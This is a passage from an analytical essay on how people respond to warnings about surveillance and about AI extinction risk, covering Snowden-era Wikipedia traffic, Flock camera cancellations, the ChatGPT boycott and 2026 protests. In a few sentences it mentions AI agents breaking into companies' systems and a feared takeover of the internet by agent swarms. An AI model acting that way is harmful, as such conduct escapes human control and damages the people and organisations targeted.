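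Participants read an article saying that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. Others read that it would probably happen, but that there was a small chance officials would vote it down. A control group read nothing about a decision.

People who thought the lower limit was certain liked it more than the control group did, while those who thought there was still a small chance of avoiding it liked it less. The two groups also differed in how much they valued the freedom they were about to lose.

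This makes sense if resentment is useful only while it might change something. An angry driver can write to an official before the vote. After the decision, staying angry only makes every journey unpleasant, so it is more comfortable to decide that slower traffic is safer. By this reasoning, Joyce's neighbours should dislike the licence-plate cameras most while the council is undecided, and some should start to see their advantages once it signs the contract.

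In 2018 Laurin published three field studies that tested a similar idea. People in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before. After a smoking ban began in Ontario, smokers remembered having smoked less in the places it covered. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his 2017 inauguration than just before.

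These studies support the general idea of rationalisation, but they don't repeat the speed-limit experiment. The bans and the inauguration were practically certain beforehand, yet the change seems to have come only when they became part of daily life, so certainty may not be enough by itself. The field studies also compared answers before and after an event rather than randomly assigning people to groups, so something else in the news could have contributed. A large repetition of the original experiment, preferably with a policy on AI, would be more useful.

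Surveys on tracking are also a reason for caution about the idea that people rationalise what they can't avoid. If they did, they should have come to like tracking as it spread. But the share who rejected the idea that a store could use their information to build a picture of them and improve its service rose from 55 percent in 2015 to 61 percent in 2022. Rejection of two other trades of this kind fell by only 3 percentage points each. People can apparently live with tracking for years without approving of it, perhaps because they still think Congress could stop it.

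People who think human extinction is certain seem unlikely to decide that it would be a good thing. They are more likely to rationalise the development of AI, for example by thinking more about cures for diseases and less about what could go wrong. They may then come to doubt a danger they once thought nobody could prevent.

### Disbelief and fatalism side by side

People who do nothing about a warning may doubt the danger or doubt that anything can be done about it. The table sorts four invented remarks about loss of control over AI by whether the speaker believes in the danger and whether the speaker believes in a remedy. Kyle and Ray appeared earlier. Joyce's sister has recently joined a letter-writing campaign, and the fourth speaker is a customer of Ray's plumbing firm.

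| | People can change what happens | People can't change what happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The danger is real** | Joyce's sister: "If enough of us keep pushing, Congress will have to do something." | Kyle: "It's going to kill us all and nobody can stop it." |
| **The danger isn't real** | Ray: "It's hype. If it ever got out of hand, the government would shut it down." | The customer: "AI will be wonderful, and you can't stop progress anyway." |

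Kyle is a fatalist, while Ray and the customer are disbelievers. The customer agrees with Kyle that AI is inevitable but is happy about it. To predict who might join a campaign, pollsters have to ask both whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone could stop it. Kyle would answer the first question like Joyce's sister and the second like the customer.

Research on climate change supports this distinction. In 2019 Jennifer Marlon and colleagues published *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, which asked Americans what made them hopeful or doubtful about dealing with global warming. Many found hope in seeing other people act. The researchers then examined how different kinds of hope and doubt were related to support for climate policies and willingness to take political action:

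- Hope that people can solve the problem together went with more support and willingness to act.
- Hope that God or nature will take care of it went with less.
- Doubt that people will do enough went with more.
- Doubt that humans can influence the climate at all went with less.

A pessimist who thinks politicians will do too little has a reason to put pressure on them, but a fatalist who thinks no human action could help does not. Kyle's remark could express either view. He may be easy to recruit if he means that Congress won't act unless people force it to, but he probably won't join if he means that nobody could control such a powerful AI even with every government's help.

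These are correlations, so they don't show that changing people's hopes would change what they do. People may become hopeful after joining a campaign because they meet others who care. The climate findings also don't completely separate fatalism from disbelief. A person who says that humans can't influence the climate may think it is too late to act or that the warming is natural. Researchers could avoid this confusion in surveys about AI by asking separately whether the danger is real and whether anything can be done about it.

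### Why one message rarely suits both

A campaigner who wants to persuade both Ray and Kyle has to change different beliefs in each. Rogers's first version of protection motivation theory, which multiplied beliefs together, helps show why. Suppose a person's reason to join a campaign depends on the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the chance that, if it is, the campaign would prevent it. The percentages are invented.

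| | Chance the danger is real | Chance the campaign would prevent it | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ray now | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Ray after evidence of danger | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Ray after evidence that campaigns work | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Kyle now | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Kyle after evidence of danger | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Kyle after evidence that campaigns work | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Few people do this calculation before deciding whether to write a letter, and as with severity and susceptibility, people may not really multiply their beliefs. But the table shows that a convincing message can still make no difference. An article about AI agents attacking computers might change Ray's mind, but Kyle already believes what it says. Kyle might be encouraged by a history of successful campaigns, though Ray would see no reason to campaign.

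The wrong message can also do harm. More evidence of danger may frighten Kyle without giving him anything to do, which in Witte's model leads to avoidance or denial. Encouraging news about efforts to make AI safe may confirm Ray's view that someone is dealing with it. In the Oxford experiment, the hopeful article raised people's estimates of extinction risk less than the fearful one did.

A single message can describe both the danger and the remedy, as Witte recommends. The remedy can also make the danger easier for some disbelievers to accept. Campbell and Kay found that Republicans were more willing to accept a climate forecast when they liked the proposed solution. But a combined message has less room for each part, and Ray may stop reading before he reaches the remedy. If he thinks the companies are advertising, he also needs a source he trusts, which Kyle already has. A campaigner who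 can talk to people individually should ask what they think before choosing what to tell them.

### Holding both views at once

A person can disbelieve warnings about one danger and be fatalistic about another. Ray thinks talk of extinction is hype, but he may think that AI will take his bookkeeper's job and that no plumbing firm in Ohio can prevent it. Joyce is fatalistic about AI but hopeful about the cameras. A survey that gave each of them a single label would not show this.

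People can hold both views about the same danger without contradicting themselves: "It's probably nonsense, and if it's true we're finished anyway." This opinion is difficult to change because a campaigner who overcomes one doubt still has to deal with the other. Both percentages in the table above are close to zero for these people, so raising only one leaves the product small.

The order in which a person gives the two reasons is sometimes more revealing. Suppose Joyce shows Ray so much evidence that he admits AI could escape human control, and the next morning he tells her it's too late to do anything. He may have reached that conclusion honestly overnight. He may also have wanted a new reason to stay out of it. Joyce could have made this easier to judge by asking him, before showing him the evidence, what he thought people should do if the warnings were true.

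## What people did after warnings about surveillance

Digital resignation is common, but some people have acted after warnings about surveillance. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, some people seem to have become more careful about what they read and searched for. In 2026, others deleted an app or persuaded their local council to take down cameras.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

The leaks made a long-standing secret front-page news within days, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure the public's reaction. If the news made people afraid of being watched, traffic to sensitive web pages should have dropped in June 2013. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for such a drop on Wikipedia.

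Penney started from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles in the English Wikipedia. People opened these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one straight line to the monthly totals before the leaks and another to the totals afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines in June 2013. This method, called an interrupted time series, accounts for traffic that was already rising or falling.

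The first analysis found a 34 percent fall in traffic to the 48 articles, but the page on Hamas distorted that result. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. Without that page, the fall was 24 percent. Traffic to the other 47 articles had been growing before the leaks and shrank month by month afterwards.

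Wikipedia as a whole also lost traffic that June, so Penney compared several groups of articles:

| Articles | Fall in June 2013 |
| --- | --- |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% |
| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% |
| 23 on security agencies and related topics | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Subtracting the general fall of 15 percent leaves a fall in visits of about 10 percent that the leaks may have caused. The comparison with security agencies is less clear than Penney suggests. He writes that the 19 percent fall for security agencies was not statistically significant, but the figures in his appendix show that it was. That fall shrinks to 7 percent only after a correction for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next. The same correction barely changes the result for the most sensitive articles.

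The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, praises Penney's care but points out that he counted only desktop visits. Readers were moving to phones at the time, which may explain some of the slow decline after June 2013 but can't easily explain a sudden drop in a single month.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's findings as evidence in its lawsuit against the National Security Agency (NSA), so the Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review them. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that Penney's model assumes a single change in June 2013, so an earlier change can appear to be an effect of the leaks. Traffic to 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. Salzberg also added data up to November 2018 and found no long-term decline.

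Some of these objections are weak. An article that had its busiest month in 2012 because of a news story can still lose readers in June 2013. Salzberg also complained that only half of the monthly totals fell within Penney's 95 percent confidence band, but such a band shows where the trend line probably lies, so many monthly totals can fall outside it.

Salzberg's observation that total traffic was highest in April 2013 is a more serious objection. Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April, and many people presumably looked up terrorism in the following weeks. Part of the fall in June may have been that curiosity wearing off. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, called Salzberg's analysis flawed, but the court decided the case on other grounds. It ruled in December 2019 that Wikimedia had not presented enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications,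 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*.

The leaks probably deterred some readers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that the effect was permanent is weak, because Penney's data ends after 14 months and Salzberg's later figures suggest it was not.

### Google searches and changed habits

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had earlier asked people to rate the sensitivity of 282 Google search terms and then studied searches for those terms in 11 countries. Penney puts the fall they found in sensitive searches at 5 percent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes a small but definite fall in US searches that might interest the government, while searches in general kept increasing. StatsChat called one news report's claim that Americans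 had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration".

Priceonomics also reports that people in other countries cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. Americans seem to have worried more about looking like terrorists than about someone learning their secrets.

Marthews and Tucker could not count searches because Google publishes only the relative popularity of a search term, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their study may also have missed people who made the same searches on another search engine. Penney describes a later study by Sören Preibusch, who examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. People's behaviour changed straight after the leaks, but the changes "faded quickly". Bing's users may not be typical, and his data stops in January 2014.

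In a Pew Research Center survey of 475 American adults published in 2015, 87 percent had heard of the surveillance programmes. Of those who had heard of them, about a third said they had changed how they used the internet or their phones, 14 percent said they talked face to face more often instead of by phone or online, and 13 percent (only about 54 people) said they had avoided certain words online. Some may have misremembered when or why they changed.

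### How fear can lead to silence

A chilling effect is when people hold back from lawful speech, reading or association because they think they may be watched. If Penney is right, this happened on Wikipedia, where reading about a dirty bomb is legal and may be part of following the news. He also asked 415 people online to rate from 1 to 5 how likely reading about each of the 48 topics was to get them in trouble with the government, and how likely they would be to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. They rated the risk of trouble low and the likelihood of avoidance higher, at 2.62 on average. This fits the legal scholar Daniel Solove's theory that people censor themselves partly because they fear embarrassment or being labelled deviant, even when they don't expect to be prosecuted.

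A reader who avoids an article because she fears surveillance may be, in Leventhal's terms, controlling the danger to herself. If she never opens the article, nobody can find it in her records. But the surveillance continues, and her avoidance doesn't pressure anyone to stop it. Avoiding the article takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on anyone else, so it is much easier than campaigning against surveillance. A government that wants fewer people to discuss a subject may even welcome such avoidance.

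Silence is also hard to use as evidence in court, because nobody can observe what people would have said or read without the surveillance. In 1972 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the army's surveillance of civilians, ruling that a "subjective" chill on speech was not a specific enough harm. In 2013, a few months before Snowden's leaks, it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance for similar reasons. Penney hoped traffic data would provide firmer evidence.

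The same warning can make some people cautious and lead others to demand new rules. After Snowden's disclosures, Wikimedia and eight other organisations sued, and in 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

There is less evidence about newer AI tools. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in a 2023 study that local governments in China bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Some people may have stayed at home because they feared the cameras, which would be a chilling effect, but police may also have used the cameras to find organisers.

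Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published experiments in 2024 in which people did a task while believing that either an AI or a person was monitoring them. Those who thought it was an AI came up with fewer ideas and criticised the monitoring more. People may complain more freely during a short task for researchers than they would to an employer, because they have little to lose.

### The weekend people deleted ChatGPT

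On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic lost its own. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Altman said OpenAI's contract contained the same limits, but many users did not believe him or did not care, and calls to "Cancel ChatGPT" spread online.

Ekpotu (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, reports figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app was 295 percent higher than the day before, or almost four times as large. The article doesn't give the number of deletions, so its percentages don't support its claim that OpenAI lost "millions" of customers that weekend.

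Some news reports compared the 295 percent rise in uninstalls with 9 percent, the typical change from one day to the next. Readers could easily mistake the 9 percent for the share of users who delete the app each day. At that rate, if nobody joined, more than half the users would be gone after eight days.

New downloads of ChatGPT fell much less, by 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, to about 17 percent below Friday's level. Downloads of Claude rose by 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, to about twice Thursday's level. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

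Claude's rise had other causes besides the contract. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude had ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran advertisements during the Super Bowl. It had stayed in the top ten since then, so the boycott may have helped only with the last few places. On Google's app store, ChatGPT still ranked second on the Monday, ahead of Claude in fifth.

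People also had different reasons for leaving ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, some mentioned a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports President Trump. Others may have objected mainly to autonomous weapons, or downloaded Claude because it was in the news. Sensor Tower's counts of what people did with the apps don't show how many were afraid of surveillance.

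The protest may have had some effect on OpenAI. Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. He had already said that the contract prohibited mass surveillance, so it is unclear how much the new wording changed.

Sensor Tower's figures cover only that weekend, so they don't show how many people reinstalled ChatGPT in the following months. People can also delete the app and keep using the same account on the website. Frightening messages have more effect on one-time actions, such as deleting an app, than on repeated ones, such as deciding not to use ChatGPT each time it would be useful.

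### How many towns removed their cameras

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, sells licence-plate cameras to police departments, businesses and neighbourhoods. The cameras also record a vehicle's make, model and colour. Police can search images from other towns in Flock's network, so a department in one state may be able to trace a car through another state. The company says it has over 120,000 cameras in the United States.

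Many towns have ended their contracts with Flock since 2025, but published counts range from 23 to 284. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) gives an early count. TechSpot (2026) reports a count by Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, and Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* reports one by DeFlock, which maps the cameras and campaigns against them. The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing two cities over licence-plate cameras, lists individual towns and counties.

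| Count | Period | Places | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan Public | January 2025 to February 2026 | At least 30 | Contracts cancelled or cameras switched off |
| DeFlock, in Axios | From July 2026 to the following month | 23 | Contracts ended or rejected, or cameras switched off |
| Secure Justice, in TechSpot | 2021 to about the end of August 2026 | 214, including 90 in August | Cities and counties that dropped Flock |
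| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 | Cancelled contracts, but not pauses or changes of supplier |

The Institute for Justice and Secure Justice counts differ mostly because they cover different dates. At least 119 of the institute's 284 entries are from September and October, after the Secure Justice count. Up to the end of August, the institute had no more than 165 entries, compared with 214 for Secure Justice, which started four years earlier. The institute also leaves out places such as Denver, which replaced Flock with a rival, Axon. Its total is slightly too high because Newport, Kentucky, appears twice.

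Flock says its new city partnerships in 2026 have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one. This can be true even though cancellations are rising quickly. More than 5,000 communities use Flock's products, so even 284 losses would be about one in 18. But Flock has not published the number of new customers. Its count of nonrenewals may also include only contracts that towns allowed to expire, while the most common outcome on the institute's list is early termination. If Flock left out early terminations, its ratio would greatly understate the losses. The ratio also predates the cancellations of September and October.

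### How a council changes its mind

Residents' objections led the council in Flagstaff, Arizona, to vote to end its contract for all 36 of the city's Flock cameras. Late in 2025, the police department had responded to complaints by withdrawing the city's data from Flock's national and state-wide searches and keeping images for 14 days instead of 30. At a council meeting in December, the deputy chief called the cameras valuable, but most of the residents who spoke had concerns about them. Mayor Becky Daggett said she had first hoped to keep the cameras with stricter rules, then realised that the community had lost trust in Flock.

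Local governments have sometimes dropped surveillance cameras after relatively few residents objected. In Davidson County, North Carolina, the commissioners ended their contract after 14 people spoke against the cameras at a hearing. In Wylie, Texas, the council voted not to renew its contract after receiving a petition from 700 residents. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, cancelled its contract one day after approving it.

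These examples exaggerate Joyce's chances, because the Institute for Justice lists only places that cancelled. There may be many towns where 14 people spoke and the council kept its cameras. Michigan Public mentions that some cities debated the cameras and kept them because of their value to the police. To estimate Joyce's chances, a researcher would also need to count the meetings where people objected and the council kept the cameras.

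Cancelling a contract also doesn't always end the surveillance. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other local governments still have cameras within the city. Flock has cut the time it normally keeps images from 30 days to seven and made its software for detecting misuse mandatory. These changes may protect people in towns that never cancelled, but DeFlock rejected them as inadequate.

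### The lost dog in the Super Bowl advertisement

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, also advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2026. Its advertisement showed Search Party, a feature that looks for a lost dog in footage from participating homes in the neighbourhood. Many viewers found it creepy because it seemed the same technology could look for a person.

Ring had also planned to connect a different feature to Flock's software, so that police could request footage from private homes more easily. The companies cancelled the plan after the advertisement. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Ring as saying that the connection would have taken more time and resources than expected. The public reaction may have influenced the decision, but neither company gave it as the reason, and Flock said the decision had nothing to do with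 the advertisement.

Gioino links the reaction to the cities that cancelled their Flock contracts, but several of her examples had cancelled before it. Hillsborough, North Carolina, cancelled in October 2025, Flagstaff and Eugene in December, and Santa Cruz on 13 January. Cancellations didn't jump afterwards either. The Institute for Justice lists ten for December, seven for January, five for February and four for March, and the big increase came in August.

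The advertisement may still have helped later campaigns by making more people think about what networks of cameras can do. It also made the idea easy to picture by showing one camera after another searching for the same animal. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, said he was not sure how much of the anger on social media reflected wider public opinion. The figures for February and March are consistent with his doubt, although councils often need months to act.

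### Immigration, misuse and money

Fear of surveillance was only one reason for the cancellations. Early in 2026, many campaigns focused on President Trump's crackdown on immigration. Several cities discovered that they had shared their data more widely than they realised, and that the Border Patrol had searched it. Flock had denied having federal contracts, then admitted to pilot programmes with two agencies. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, was already worried about this when an immigration agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis on 7 January. She told Michigan Public that the killing made her more certain that her city should leave the network. The city voted to leave six days after the killing.

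Immigration can't explain every case. Lago Vista, Texas, favoured Trump by 20 points in 2024, and its council voted unanimously to end its contract. Catherine Crump, a law professor quoted by TechSpot, thinks reports of particular searches spread the concern beyond privacy campaigners. A Texas sheriff's office had searched for a woman who had had an abortion, and federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show, so people with very different politics could each find a use to object to.

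By August, much of the news was about police officers who misused the cameras for personal reasons. Axios describes an investigation in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, which found that one officer had used them more than 40 times to track a former partner. Such cases make the warning more convincing because they show that the danger has already happened to a particular person. They may also explain why cancellations increased so much that month, though a few well-publicised votes could also have encouraged other councils to cancel.

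Cost also mattered. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and Killingworth, Connecticut, decided that cameras were not worth the cost. Officials may not always give their real reasons. They might cite the budget when they are tired of complaints, or privacy when they want to save money.

State governments forced some local decisions to end camera use. Florida revoked permits for the cameras on state roads, and four neighbouring counties then ended their contracts. Plano, Texas, switched its cameras off when the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology. Residents may have had little influence on these decisions, although state politicians may have been responding to the same public anger.

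One cancellation can also lead to another. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. In and around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, several police agencies jointly announced their departure after learning that their data had gone out of state. The 284 entries are therefore not all independent decisions, and public fear directly caused only some of them.

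### Visible cameras and invisible data

People who campaigned against Flock and ChatGPT had some advantages that people who read about Snowden lacked. Licence-plate cameras are visible on familiar roads, and DeFlock's map shows the locations of more than 76,000 of them. Residents have one company to blame. They can sign a petition or attend a meeting, and a handful of local politicians can then vote to remove the cameras. People who joined the ChatGPT boycott could delete the app with a few taps and download a free alternative.

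Snowden described a secretive agency that conducted surveillance through cables and several large companies. The public couldn't remove the cables, and few people could give up the internet. Decisions about the surveillance were up to Congress and the courts, so the easiest immediate response for an ordinary reader was to avoid certain web pages. People who want to stop AI companies from building dangerous systems also have no simple local vote to win.

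In *Digital whiplash*, the philosopher Katherine Dormandy (2020) offers a psychological explanation for the difference. She argues that humans are good at noticing someone who watches them in person, because creaking doors and glances put them on alert. Digital surveillance gives few signs that anyone can see or hear. A phone feels the same whether or not it is sending its location to a company. The few signs that exist, such as privacy settings, are hard to find and can change without notice.

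People therefore know about digital surveillance mostly in theory, which she thinks motivates them less than direct experience does. She adds that the harm is gradual and hard to connect to its cause, and that phones and apps distract people from the sustained thought they would need to protect themselves. Companies also design habit-forming products, and people who give them up can lose friends or a job.

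Dormandy's argument rests on general findings about the mind, and she did not test it on people who had received a warning. The Wikipedia study is a partial counterexample, because readers seem to have reacted to surveillance they knew about only from the news. But the reaction Preibusch found faded quickly, as one would expect if such knowledge motivates people only weakly. Avoiding an article also requires none of the planning that Dormandy thinks digital technology makes difficult.

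Flock's cameras are visible, but searches of their data are not. In Bridgewater, Virginia, the council cancelled its contract after the media revealed that police across the country had searched the small town's data millions of times. Once people knew about the searches, they could point to the cameras that supplied the data and ask the council to remove them.

This explanation comes after the fact, and nobody has tested which of these advantages matters most. Campaigns against visible cameras may succeed mainly because the decision is local, or because police misuse regularly makes the news. Researchers could compare campaigns against cameras with campaigns against police software that residents can't see but the same council has to approve.

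The difference may matter more as cities add AI to cameras they already have. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told a reporter that some cities are adding real-time face recognition to their camera networks, and that the Border Patrol uses AI to look for suspicious driving patterns in licence-plate data. If a city adds face recognition through a software update, the camera looks the same, and residents may not know there is anything new to object to.

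## What people did after warnings that AI could kill everyone

People who heard in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone had no vote to attend, unlike residents who objected to Flock's cameras and could watch their council decide. Most of those giving the warning also did not tell people what to do. Some commentators soon concluded that the public was indifferent. Three months is a short time to judge a movement, but some of what people did can already be counted.

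### The warnings of September 2026

On 3 September, before the best-known warnings, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) permanently and to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison under the bill. It presented the bill as a response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

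Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was no match for the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems. This argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that he called on others to rethink their work. This advice was for AI researchers, and an ordinary reader could do little with it.

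Within a day, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the current risks low, though its headline leaves this out. The campaign group Irreplaceable quotes insiders on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. One of them, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, posted on 10 September: "i think ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down".

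In his essay, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei writes that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them, he writes, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But people who believed both Amodei and Sanders about the danger still had to choose between their remedies, because Amodei wants companies to go more slowly without halting the training of new models, while Sanders wants them to stop until a regulator is ready.

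President Trump did not accept the warnings in September, but by the end of the month he was asking AI companies to restrain themselves. On 10 September a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about extinction, and he answered, "No, I don't have any." Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for the concerns, CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). By 29 September he had met leading AI executives and was calling for "tremendous self-regulation", according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026).

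On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban AI "superintelligence". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same risks, praised the two men but did not endorse the ban, because it wanted a "more measured approach".

### Opinion before and after

Pollsters can tell whether the warnings changed opinion only if they asked the same question before and after. Quinnipiac University (2025, 2026) did this, asking in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

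| Poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | About 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The pessimistic share rose by 11 points in the year before Coxon resigned and fell by two points in the six months that include his resignation. The March poll covered 1,397 adults. If the September poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of up to four points. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect on this question in either direction, but a large one is unlikely.

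However, the question is about daily life, and someone could read Hubinger's estimate, decide that AI might well kill everyone in the 2030s, and still expect it to be useful in daily life until then. YouGov has repeatedly asked a better question, about concern that AI will end the human race, and there are slight signs of a recent rise among liberals. POLITICO's poll on human extinction ran from 13 to 15 September, just after the warnings, but without an earlier poll that used the same wording, we can't tell how many of the worried respondents already felt that way in August.

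In the same poll, 48 percent thought AI was "good enough" and wanted development to pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue, according to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). When the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options later that month, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. A campaign for a halt therefore started with the support of between 30 and 48 percent of American adults, at least when pollsters asked.

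### Counting what people did

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay published on 12 October, sums up the public response to the September warnings as "Nothing happened." Its main evidence is a London march of about 300 people and a Gallup survey of Americans' worries that did not include AI. The march was in February and the survey in March, so neither can show how people responded to the September warnings. Gallup also asked about a fixed list of 16 topics, so respondents could not have chosen AI.

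Later events are a better test. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covers a national walkout on 20 October, eight days after the essay appeared. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives rough figures for two later demonstrations. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a petition that signers send to Congress by text message.

| Date in 2026 | What people did | How many | Count from |
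| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February | Marched past AI companies' offices in London | About 300 | SmarterArticles |
| July | Signed the AI employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,171 | The statement |
| From 10 September | Signed a petition for the Sanders and Casar bill | 271 at one count | Resistbot |
| 20 October | Walked out to demand a freeze on AI, in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office in San Francisco | KQED |
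| 21 November | Attended a rally by PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on advanced AI | About 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December | Marched to Downing Street in London | Hundreds | Mills |

These numbers are small compared with the support in the polls. The 30% of American adults who want companies to stop amount to about 80 million people. KQED does not give a national total for the walkout, but even if 200 people had turned out in each of the 50 places, they would be one in 8,000 of that group. Fewer people signed the petition than signed the one against licence-plate cameras in Wylie, Texas, although supporters of the bill could also sign other petitions, including one on Irreplaceable's own site.

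The protests seem to be growing. PauseAI was also one of the two groups behind the February march, so its largest crowd more than tripled in nine months. If that growth continued, its largest crowd would reach a million people in a little over four years, whereas Amodei worries that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in the next 6 to 12 months. Two demonstrations are too few to establish a rate of growth, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of how long such growth might take.

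It is hard to say how many protesters came because of the warnings about extinction. In San Francisco some held signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the December marchers in London also objected to the growth of data centres. Irreplaceable, which organised the walkout, launched in August, before Coxon resigned, but it later used his and Hubinger's warnings to recruit people.

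Voting is even harder to interpret, because a ballot doesn't record the voter's reasons. The midterm elections on 3 November gave tens of millions of Americans an easy way to respond to the warnings. Geo News calls data centres a major issue in the campaign, but a voter who opposed one may have been thinking about her electricity bill. Very few voters in the survey Jain described put AI among their most important issues, so probably few people chose a candidate because of the danger of extinction.

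Continued use of chatbots is weak evidence that people ignored the warnings. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share of Americans who use AI for research rose from 37 percent to more than half in the year to March 2026, even as opinion of AI soured. Giving up chatbots would also do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so someone who believes Hubinger can use one without contradicting herself, much as someone who fears climate change can take a diesel bus.

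Insiders and organisations did more than the public. More people signed the employees' statement in July than protested at PauseAI's largest rally, although signing is easier than marching. After the September warnings, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, without waiting for other companies. Geo News reports that the UN Security Council planned a meeting on AI for the following week. On 12 November, according to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, citing warnings from the companies' own leaders.

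A great many people told pollsters they wanted AI to slow down or stop, but very few of them did anything visible about it. Some AI companies called for limits on their own progress, which companies rarely do.

### The participation formula

In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published a formula to explain why anyone votes in a large election. It applies equally well to a march or a letter:

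reason to take part = (chance of making a difference × benefit) − cost + duty

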